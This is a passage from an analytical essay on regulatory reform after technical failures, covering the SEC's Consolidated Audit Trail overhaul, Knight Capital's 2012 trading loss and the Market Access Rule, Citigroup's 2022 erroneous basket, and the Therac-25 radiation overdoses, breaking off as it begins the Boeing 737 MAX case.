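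The CAT was meant to bring scattered trading records together, and a single collection is easier to steal or misuse. Schiffrin, who directs securities policy at Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, finds the privacy fears overblown because exchanges and FINRA were already collecting the data. That is a weak answer because the added risk comes from combining the data.

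The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it also let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the operators to delete the personal data they already held.

Investigators who spot a suspicious pattern must now ask a broker who the customer is, often through electronic blue sheets. Brokers had expected the CAT to replace that system. SIFMA welcomes the removal of personal data but complains that its members still receive blue-sheet requests, and these positions are in tension. To resolve this, it proposes a narrower system that regulators would use only to identify account holders.

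### What the SEC would keep and what would go

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should replace the CAT, and it received hundreds of comments. In an August letter, Atkins concluded from the comments that investors and firms wanted the SEC to do more to manage and fund the system (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The SEC issued its formal proposal on November 20. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) describes the main terms.

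| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rule 613 and a joint plan of the exchanges and FINRA | A new SEC rule, 17a-26 |
| What firms report | Each order, from its origin to execution or cancellation | Substantially the same information |
| Who owns the database | A company that the exchanges and FINRA own jointly | The SEC |
| Who receives the reports | The joint company's database | The SEC or an organisation it names |
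| Who pays for it | The exchanges and FINRA one third, brokers two thirds | Congress |

Brokers should notice little change in their daily reporting, since Atkins told SEC staff in August to keep the current infrastructure and reporting formats. Under the proposal, most clocks would also have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Investigators cannot put events in order if firms' clocks differ. The public has until January 25, 2027, to comment, and Rule 613 stays in force unless the SEC adopts the replacement.

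Randall reports that the plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. That is almost exactly the difference between the first 2025 budget and the reduced budget of March 2026, so most of the saving has probably already happened, and the plan would mainly change who pays.

Most of the industry supports this. Legis1 reports that earlier in the year FINRA, Nasdaq, the exchange group Cboe and Citadel had supported funding by Congress, and SIFMA backed the proposal itself, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms that would stop paying for the database can be expected to approve, so their support is weak evidence of how much they value it.

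The plan has its own risks. It would move the data to an agency whose recent lapse with sensitive data had led to calls to remove retail investors' identifiers from the CAT. The timing is also tight. Atkins expects the transition to last until late 2027, and the right to bill brokers expires a few months later. If Congress has not provided the money by then, the CAT could lose most of its funding.

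### Would anything replace it?

When the SEC began its cuts in 2025, Schiffrin feared they were a first step towards abolishing the CAT. Atkins had helped to write Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called for ending it. The November proposal would instead keep the CAT, most likely because regulators have no substitute. The SEC calls it regulators' only source of information on orders across markets. FINRA shut down its older audit trail in 2021 after finding the CAT reliable.

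Schiffrin's main example of success is a $47 million scheme that the SEC charged in December 2022. The SEC accused one man of trading repeatedly just ahead of large trades by an accomplice's employer, a pattern that SEC staff found using the CAT. Schiffrin says the SEC could not have uncovered this misconduct otherwise. That is hard to establish, because blue sheets also list completed trades, though investigators have to know which brokers to ask about which shares. Spoofing is a stronger argument for the database because blue sheets cannot show it.

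### Two reforms compared

Citadel Securities signed a letter in favour of making the price bands permanent, but it went to court over the CAT. Its positions probably reflected how each measure affected the firm more than a general view of what was good for the market. The bands protect a trading firm from its own errors and from having its trades cancelled afterwards, while the CAT charges the firm for a record that regulators can use against it.

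Price bands and the CAT also benefit different people. A price band blocks a bad trade immediately, which directly helps the buyer or seller who would have lost money. The CAT helps investigators first, and then investors who each gain a little and will mostly never hear of the case. Its cost is also easier to see, because it has a budget that opponents can quote, while the bands run within systems that the markets need anyway.

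Trading pauses for single stocks took effect about a month after the crash, so the exchanges could soon cite results and fix faults. The CAT was only planned or partly built for its first decade, and opponents could attack its cost long before defenders could cite cases where it had helped.

Incentives explain only part of the difference. Price limits need no personal data, and the exchanges could try them on a few hundred stocks first. But a database of all trading is much less useful if half the brokers are missing from it.

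The people at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges who use the CAT want it, and even a chair who had complained about its cost chose to take it over. On the four-step scale, it is an industry-wide rule that may yet count as a lasting reform. Regulators have used it and the SEC keeps revising it, but it has been complete for only two years, and the terms on which it will continue are undecided. Under the November proposal, it would also depend on money from Congress, which the price bands have never needed.

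## Knight Capital and the rule that already existed

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. The rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Knight did not have the controls the rule required.

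### One server in eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its routers, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case against the firm, traces the failure to 2003.

That year Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop sending orders if it ran again. Nobody retested it after the change.

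In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the new code was on every server. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

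At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

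Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then set off Power Peg there too.

### What the rule required

The SEC found that Knight had broken every main part of the rule.

| Clause | What it requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
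| (b) | A documented system of controls for the risks of market access | An incomplete description, and no written procedures for installing router code or handling a serious incident |
| (c)(1)(i) | Controls that block orders exceeding a preset capital limit for the whole firm | Position limits for some trading groups, and a monitoring tool that could not stop orders |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what came out |
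| (e)(1) | A review, at least yearly, of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in SMARS |
| (e)(2) | A yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The lack of an enforced capital limit probably mattered most. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight's net positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so the account must have passed its limit almost at once. Senior staff saw shares building up in the account when the market opened. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring tool neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm. The tool also lagged during heavy trading.

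The controls in the rule did not depend on anyone foreseeing how the accident would happen. It looks at first like one of Perrow's accidents, because an old function, a reused flag and a missed server combined in a way nobody had expected. But a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the surplus whatever its cause. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

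Knight had tried to comply. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed they worked and concluded that Knight met the requirements. A review of existing controls is unlikely to reveal a missing one. The firm's written description of its controls then left out a major trading group for months. The wording of the chief executive's certificate was an honest drafting error, and the eight senior employees who signed supporting statements also believed the firm complied.

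Knight could have found the gap after an earlier accident. In October 2011 a trading desk left test data in its system after a weekend exercise and used it to generate real quotes on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised these patches as "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

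### Penalties at Knight and elsewhere

Outside investors rescued Knight within days. In July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. That October Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It did not admit or deny the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

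Exchanges had started enforcing the rule earlier. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* cites a Nasdaq settlement with the broker Jefferies from December 2011. It also notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance, so brokers learned from the Knight order how the SEC read the rule. The lack of guidance might excuse some confusion about router code or old software, but the rule explicitly required a firm-wide capital limit.

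Other large firms made similar errors after Knight's loss. On August 20, 2013, a faulty software configuration at Goldman Sachs turned provisional options orders into live ones, each priced at $1. The bank sent about 16,000 of them in less than an hour. Its system had automatic blocks for unusually heavy message traffic, but an employee lifted several. The SEC (2015) also found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it reached its capital limit. Goldman paid $7 million.

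Merrill Lynch's controls were too loose to work. One limit allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks briefly fell 99 percent in April and May 2013, while the exchanges were still phasing in the price bands. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the highest SEC penalty under the rule. Its chief executive certifications for 2013 and 2014 were also defective, so the publicity about Knight's certification had apparently not prevented a similar failure at Merrill.

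Enforcement has continued. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that in 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 for weak checks on erroneous orders at the firm and its predecessor between November 2021 and April 2026. Until July 2025 the firm also lacked a proper system for reviewing cases where traders overrode warnings. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still devotes a section to the rule. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* lists unreasonable capital and credit limits among the faults, much the same fault as Merrill's.

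### Regulation SCI and the brokers outside it

The SEC's main new rule after Knight was Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, usually called Regulation SCI. The SEC proposed it in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. Firms it covers must have written policies for keeping important systems reliable and secure, and must monitor those systems for problems and report serious disruptions.

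The regulation covers exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations, certain private trading venues, the processors that combine market data, and some clearing agencies. It covers brokers only if they run a large enough trading venue. WilmerHale noted in 2013 that several of the SEC's complaints about Knight, such as untested old code and no second check on an installation, resembled the proposed regulation's requirements. But the regulation would not have applied to most brokers' order routers.

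The SEC does enforce it. On the evening of January 23, 2023, NYSE staff meant to shut down a backup trading system but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check on the backup then failed. Staff attributed this to unfinished maintenance and marked the check as resolved without investigating fully, much as someone at NASA had closed the O-ring problem. The next morning, the exchange skipped the opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities. Some first trades were at prices far from the rest of the market, which distorted the price bands and led to pauses in 84 stocks, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026). InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure* reports that NYSE paid member firms more than $5.77 million for losses and added new monitoring.

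In April 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to certain large brokers and other entities. It withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 other unfinished proposals, according to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. A mass withdrawal is weak evidence about the merits of any one proposal. The SEC (2025) stated that any further action would need a new proposal.

### Regulation AT

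The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed going further but achieved less. Prompted by the flash crash and Knight's loss, it asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading in 2013, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required certain automated trading firms to register. Trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges would have had to apply specified checks to orders. The proposal would also have let the CFTC demand a registered firm's source code without a subpoena.

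The industry objected to most of this, especially the source code provision. A revised version in 2016 reduced the three layers of checks to two, but firms still found it too prescriptive and costly. The commissioners voted 3-2 in June 2020 to withdraw both versions. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), chairman Heath Tarbert argues that the proposal would have frozen a 2015 list of controls while markets and computers kept changing.

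Tarbert had a point about fixed lists, but it does not explain why the CFTC also dropped direct duties for trading firms. The Market Access Rule puts duties on brokers without prescribing particular software, and it has lasted. The CFTC adopted its replacement in December 2020, according to Rosen (2020), in *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*. It consists of three principles for exchanges, which must have rules against disruptions from electronic trading, put risk controls on all electronic orders and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* notes that the principles, as proposed, did not require any specific set of controls. Exchanges should therefore still check every electronic futures order, but after it has left the trading firm where any mistake was made.

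### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then looked at a box that normally displayed the basket's value. Because a price feed was down, the system multiplied the quantity by minus one, and the box read -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

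A single pop-up then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A second pop-up gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that some controls worked. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the basket, and later checks suspended most of the rest. The trading program was also set to spread its sales over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen about 4 percent. The firm ultimately lost $48 million.

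Citigroup already had a control that would have stopped the entire basket. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, nine months after Knight's failure. The London desk had no such block until Citigroup added one 11 days after the error.

British rules already required firms to prevent erroneous orders, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, had repeatedly told Citigroup that its controls were inadequate. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists criticisms from 2018 onwards, including a November 2020 complaint about insufficient checks before trades. In August 2020, internal auditors had warned that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides.

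Citigroup had even had an accident much like Knight's. In January 2021 it switched off some checks it considered redundant, and a software bug also disabled its control on duplicate orders. That May its router turned one client's order into more than a million child orders, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour, but Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the bug had disabled the control that should have triggered an alert. The firm corrected that fault within two days, but the London desk operated for another year without its basket limit.

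The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The PRA's action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Unlike Knight's penalty, the fines exceeded the trading loss.

### Punishment by the market

These events can be read as a success for market discipline. Knight bore most of the cost of its own error and lost its independence, which gave competitors a reason to check their own systems. The New York basket limit may reflect that lesson, although its timing doesn't prove it. Citigroup's controls also blocked or suspended about 94 percent of the mistaken basket, and none of the later errors described here threatened to ruin the firm responsible.

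But fear of ruin does little to prevent errors that are merely embarrassing. Exchanges often cancel clearly mistaken trades, which spares the firm much of the loss. A spokesman for Merrill's owner, Bank of America, says in InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* that exchanges cancelled most of the erroneous trades and that the bank knew of no client who was harmed. A bank that expects this outcome has limited reason to tighten its controls before a regulator intervenes.

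The loss fell mostly on Knight itself, which also helps explain why wider reform stayed partial. Some investors got worse prices because of Knight and others got better ones, so there was no obvious group of victims to demand a new law. The SEC already had a suitable rule and could reasonably choose to enforce it. The Market Access Rule counts as a lasting reform because it binds all brokers with market access and regulators were still using it 15 years after its adoption. It has stayed current largely because each firm sets its own limits and must review them every year, but that freedom also allowed Merrill to set a limit more than 60 times a stock's daily trading volume.

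## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 overdoses continued for 19 months because the machine's manufacturer and the hospitals kept finding other explanations for patients' burns. Knight's failure, by contrast, lasted 45 minutes, and everyone there soon knew something was badly wrong.

The Therac-25 overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company better known for nuclear reactors, had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States.

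### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a target, which produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which also had a third position where staff used a mirror and a lamp to line up the patient with the beam off. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient with almost nothing to weaken it.

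Older machines guarded against this with interlocks, independent devices that physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, basing it partly on code from earlier models. AECL excluded programming errors from its March 1983 safety analysis. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion but did not justify the figure.

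The Therac-25 stopped often. One therapist counted an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most faults only "paused" the machine, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. The screen sometimes showed only "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, which is a small example of the normalization of deviance.

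### Six overdoses and their explanations

The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on June 3, 1985. A 61-year-old woman with breast cancer felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. He eventually estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a normal treatment is about 200. Her doctors had never seen an overdose that large and kept sending her back to the same machine. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. AECL did not investigate even after she sued in November.

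On July 26 a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P and got the same result, and after five attempts the machine locked. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November. According to the autopsy, had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

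AECL took the Hamilton injury seriously but could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer, so they redesigned the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch. The company then told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It also told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause, which left it without a sound basis for that figure.

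A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic wanted more than new switches and recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. It also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to shut the machine down fully. AECL did not install the device and only reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

The safety claim also misled hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, where a woman developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985. Staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why its machine could not have caused the injury and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later wrote that staff had ruled out an overdose because AECL had promised a safety improvement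 of five orders of magnitude.

More is known about the next two accidents, at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons and quickly corrected the entry. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and its display indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation. She pressed P to continue the treatment. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later. AECL's engineers said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the center put the machine back into use on April 7.

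Four days later the same operator made the same correction and saw the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she heard the patient moaning. He died on May 1.

The sixth overdose took place at Yakima on January 17, 1987, after AECL had identified the fault behind the Tyler accidents. A man due to receive 86 rads got perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 and died in April. His burn was striped, like one that staff had failed to explain a year earlier.

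The hospitals' mistakes are easier to excuse than AECL's. At first each hospital had only one strange injury to go on, and AECL had assured both Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar cases. AECL could have connected the cases. By the time its staff gave the Tyler physicist that assurance, they had already dealt with the Hamilton case and received the letter from Yakima.

### Two software faults

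Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, took the machine out of service after the second accident and worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. They found that it depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type quickly.

The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which parts of a program finish. After the operator filled in the prescription, the software took about eight seconds to set a group of magnets. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time, but it stopped checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the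 instruments that measured the dose gave a low reading because the radiation overwhelmed them.

The fault behind the last Yakima accident was a counting error. During setup, the program ran the same test several hundred times, and a stored number determined whether it checked the turntable. Zero meant no check was needed. The program should have set the number to a fixed nonzero value, but it added one on each pass. The number was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable still at the mirror.

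Nobody knows for certain which faults caused the first three overdoses. An FDA official thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident. If so, the new microswitches did not address that cause.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on the center's Therac-20, an older model, blew whenever new students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription and found that the machine had the same bug as the Therac-25. Independent circuits on the Therac-20, however, detected the bad settings and kept the beam off.

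Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 provides about the best evidence for hardware interlocks that an accident history can. The machines differed in other ways, but the Therac-20's blown fuses show that its interlocks stopped the fault. The interlocks also hid the fault, because for years users saw the blown fuses as only a nuisance. AECL reused routines from the Therac-20, where the hardware had made their errors harmless, but left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25.

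### How users and the FDA forced a repair

The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. On April 15, 1986, AECL sent its customers a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape its contacts open, so that nobody could edit a prescription. The letter did not mention a hazard. On May 2 the FDA declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to send another letter, partly because the first gave no reason for disabling the key. The FDA also demanded a corrective action plan.

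Physicists from the hospitals formed a user group that summer and began to share information. Some had already added their own safeguards, including an interlock at a Vancouver clinic that AECL called redundant. The users disagreed. In March 1987 the group called a meeting of AECL, the hospitals and both countries' regulators, who agreed in a day on what the machine needed. AECL refused to release its source code and said an independent evaluation of the software might not be possible.

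AECL's first plan, in June 1986, combined software changes with one new shutdown circuit. The FDA spent months asking for test plans and documentation, which AECL supplied slowly or did not have. The last Yakima accident followed, and AECL offered what it called a simple software fix for it. The FDA would not accept this alone. According to Leveson and Turner, an FDA director wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. In February 1987 the FDA required a hardware interlock on the turntable, and US and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine.

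The FDA's performance was weakest in the nine months before that. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the last Yakima overdose, but AECL had not yet installed them. The FDA was right to reject a vague plan, but in the meantime it let hospitals keep treating patients on machines with taped-down keys.

The final plan, dated July 21, 1987, was AECL's fifth revision. Its main hardware controls did not depend on every software bug having been found.

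| Hardware control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Single-pulse shutdown | Cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, independently of the software |
| Turntable sensor | Measures the turntable's position separately and shows it to the operator |
| Turntable interlock | Blocks the beam when the turntable is at the mirror or between positions |
| Bending-magnet interlock | Ensures that the target and filter are in place in X-ray mode |
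| Foot switch | Stops certain parts of the machine from moving unless the operator holds it down |

The Hamilton consultant had recommended the sensor almost two years earlier. The plan also corrected both known faults, replaced the cryptic messages and turned every dose-related pause into a full shutdown. Hospitals resumed routine treatment in August 1987. A later safety analysis led AECL to add interlocks for beam scanning and energy selection, because a consultant who had inspected the code for those functions could not be confident in it. AECL expected to finish the hardware by mid-1989.

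There is no known overdose on a refitted machine. This is limited evidence that the refit made the machines safe, because there were only eleven Therac-25s and they had also run from 1983 to mid-1985 without a known accident. The design is better evidence, because the new hardware should stop the beam even if either of the two proven faults returned.

On the four-step scale this was a patch, although an exceptionally thorough one. It repaired AECL's product and bound no other manufacturer.

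### The rules that came later

There is little direct evidence that the Therac-25 led to much of today's regulation of medical software, though popular accounts often say it did. The evidence varies considerably from rule to rule.

The best-documented effect is on the FDA's procedures. Leveson and Turner report that after the accidents the agency began to improve its reporting system and extend its guidelines to software. By September 1988 it had drafted guidance for staff who review computer-controlled devices. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already published *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls* (1981) four years before the first overdose.

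The House science committee also began an inquiry in 1986, after a radiation therapy machine, almost certainly the Therac-25, killed patients. *House Study Exposes Bad Software*, a December 1989 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported the committee's conclusion that the FDA and other agencies lacked adequate means to test software. By then, however, the committee was mainly concerned with how the government buys software, and its examples included a bomber and a warship.

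The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended reporting duties to hospitals. Until then only manufacturers and importers had to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, and many did not. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from reported in any given year. The Therac-25 case fits this pattern, since the FDA seems not to have learned of the Marietta injury until after the Tyler accidents.

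The Therac-25 was part of the evidence for the law, but artificial heart valves and the general failure to report problems probably weighed more. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), written for the House health subcommittee the year before the act, lists the Therac-25 as case 39 of the 48 most serious recalls in six years, in an entry covering five accelerators. The same list includes three recalls of one family of heart valves, covering more than 15,000 valves, with patient deaths in each recall.

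Even if the act had been in force, the response to the first overdose might have been no faster. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The Marietta patient survived, and her hospital's physicist had already telephoned AECL. A formal report would have been harder to ignore than a phone call, but someone at the hospital would first have had to believe the machine was at fault.

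The 1990 act also gave the FDA power to regulate how companies design devices, which it used in 1996 to introduce design controls. These require manufacturers to write down what a device must do, review the design, test it against those requirements and keep records of changes. Manufacturers must also validate software and analyse risks where appropriate. The rule covers work that AECL had neglected, since the company had produced little documentation and no software test plan. But the FDA justified the rule mainly with statistics on hundreds of recalls over six years, of which the Therac-25 would have been one. The FDA attributed about 44 percent of the quality problems behind those recalls to design.

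The link to IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, is weaker still. The standard appeared in 2006, 19 years after the repair. It classifies software by how badly a failure could hurt someone and requires more work for the more dangerous classes. The original text required manufacturers to assume that the software would fail when classifying it, whereas AECL had put the probability of a failure at one in 100 billion. It also allowed a lower class if a hardware safeguard reduced the danger. These rules closely fit the Therac-25 case, but that may only mean that the case had become the standard teaching example by then. Following IEC 62304 is voluntary in the United States, and the FDA accepts it as evidence of sound development.

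The reporting and design duties qualify as lasting reforms, regardless of how much the Therac-25 contributed to them. The reporting duties are still in force. On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of the 1996 rule with requirements based on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices, but the duty to control design carried over, including for devices that run on software. The change also gave FDA inspectors access to companies' internal audit reports, which the old rule had largely shielded.

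### Overdoses since the Therac-25

The rules have not ended accidents of this kind. A 2010 New York Times series on radiation injuries described a case at St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan in March 2005, where a computer crashed while a physicist was saving a plan to treat a man's tongue cancer. The instructions for the collimator, a set of metal leaves that shapes the beam, were lost. The machine treated him on three days with the leaves wide open, at about seven times the intended dose, and he died in 2007. As with the Therac-25, no safeguard independent of the software stopped the beam when the settings were wrong.

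*Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) reports that software failures accounted for 6 percent of US device recalls from 1983 to 1997 and 11.3 percent from 1999 to 2005. Between 2002 and 2010, more than 500 software-related recalls affected over 1.5 million devices. These figures are hard to interpret because more than half of the devices on the US market involved software by 2006, so software's share of recalls would have risen even if the code had become safer. A recall can also mean that someone caught a fault before it caused harm.

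Fu blames most of the problems on poor requirements, the statements of what a device must do. One of his examples of a good requirement is that the machine should stop if the dose exceeds the prescription. He points out that the standard IEC 62304 covers software development but not the requirements themselves, where many faults begin. A company could therefore follow the standard closely and still build a device to the wrong requirements.

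Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, makes the same criticism of nearly all standards for safety-critical software. Looking back after 30 years, she still called the FDA's original response impressive, but judged its later follow-through and its current regulation of device software weak. In her view, the FDA emphasizes reporting accelerator accidents more than preventing them. She also found that engineers in many industries were still replacing hardware safeguards with software and trusting calculated probabilities over experience.

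Leveson's counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety program, which began after the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963. The program accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, which excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, but by 2017 it had gone 54 years without losing one in the program. The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, which regulates thousands of products from companies it does not own. But a rule like the Navy's would have immediately excluded AECL's claim of an improvement of five orders of magnitude.

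Her verdict on the FDA seems right about prevention but somewhat harsh overall. She offers no accident rates, and nobody can tell from a series of cases whether radiotherapy has become more or less dangerous without knowing how many treatments are delivered safely. The reporting duties she finds insufficient are also much better than those in place in 1985. Still, the most specific lesson of the accidents was that software should never be the only safeguard between a patient and a lethal beam. The FDA required AECL to follow this principle but never made it a general requirement for medical devices.

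### One paper in place of an inquiry

Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole. The FDA examined the machine to decide whether AECL's repairs were adequate, not to find out how the company had come to build it that way. Lawsuits might have revealed more, but the parties settled. In one case, lawyers tried to question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but the case settled before they could. None of the AECL employees they did question could describe the programmer's training or experience.

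Most of what engineers now know about the Therac-25 therefore comes from Leveson and Turner, who published six years after the last overdose and could only infer much of what had happened inside AECL. Their article was still getting many downloads in 2017, and the same magazine later published *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of the events. Few engineering failures have been written about for so long. But an article cannot stop a company from leaving out an interlock to save money, and if Leveson and Turner had not gone through the files, even the account of what went wrong might have stayed in them.

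## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Unlike the Therac-25, the Boeing 737 MAX drew at least half a dozen official investigations. Two of the planes crashed within five months: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made the plane's software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

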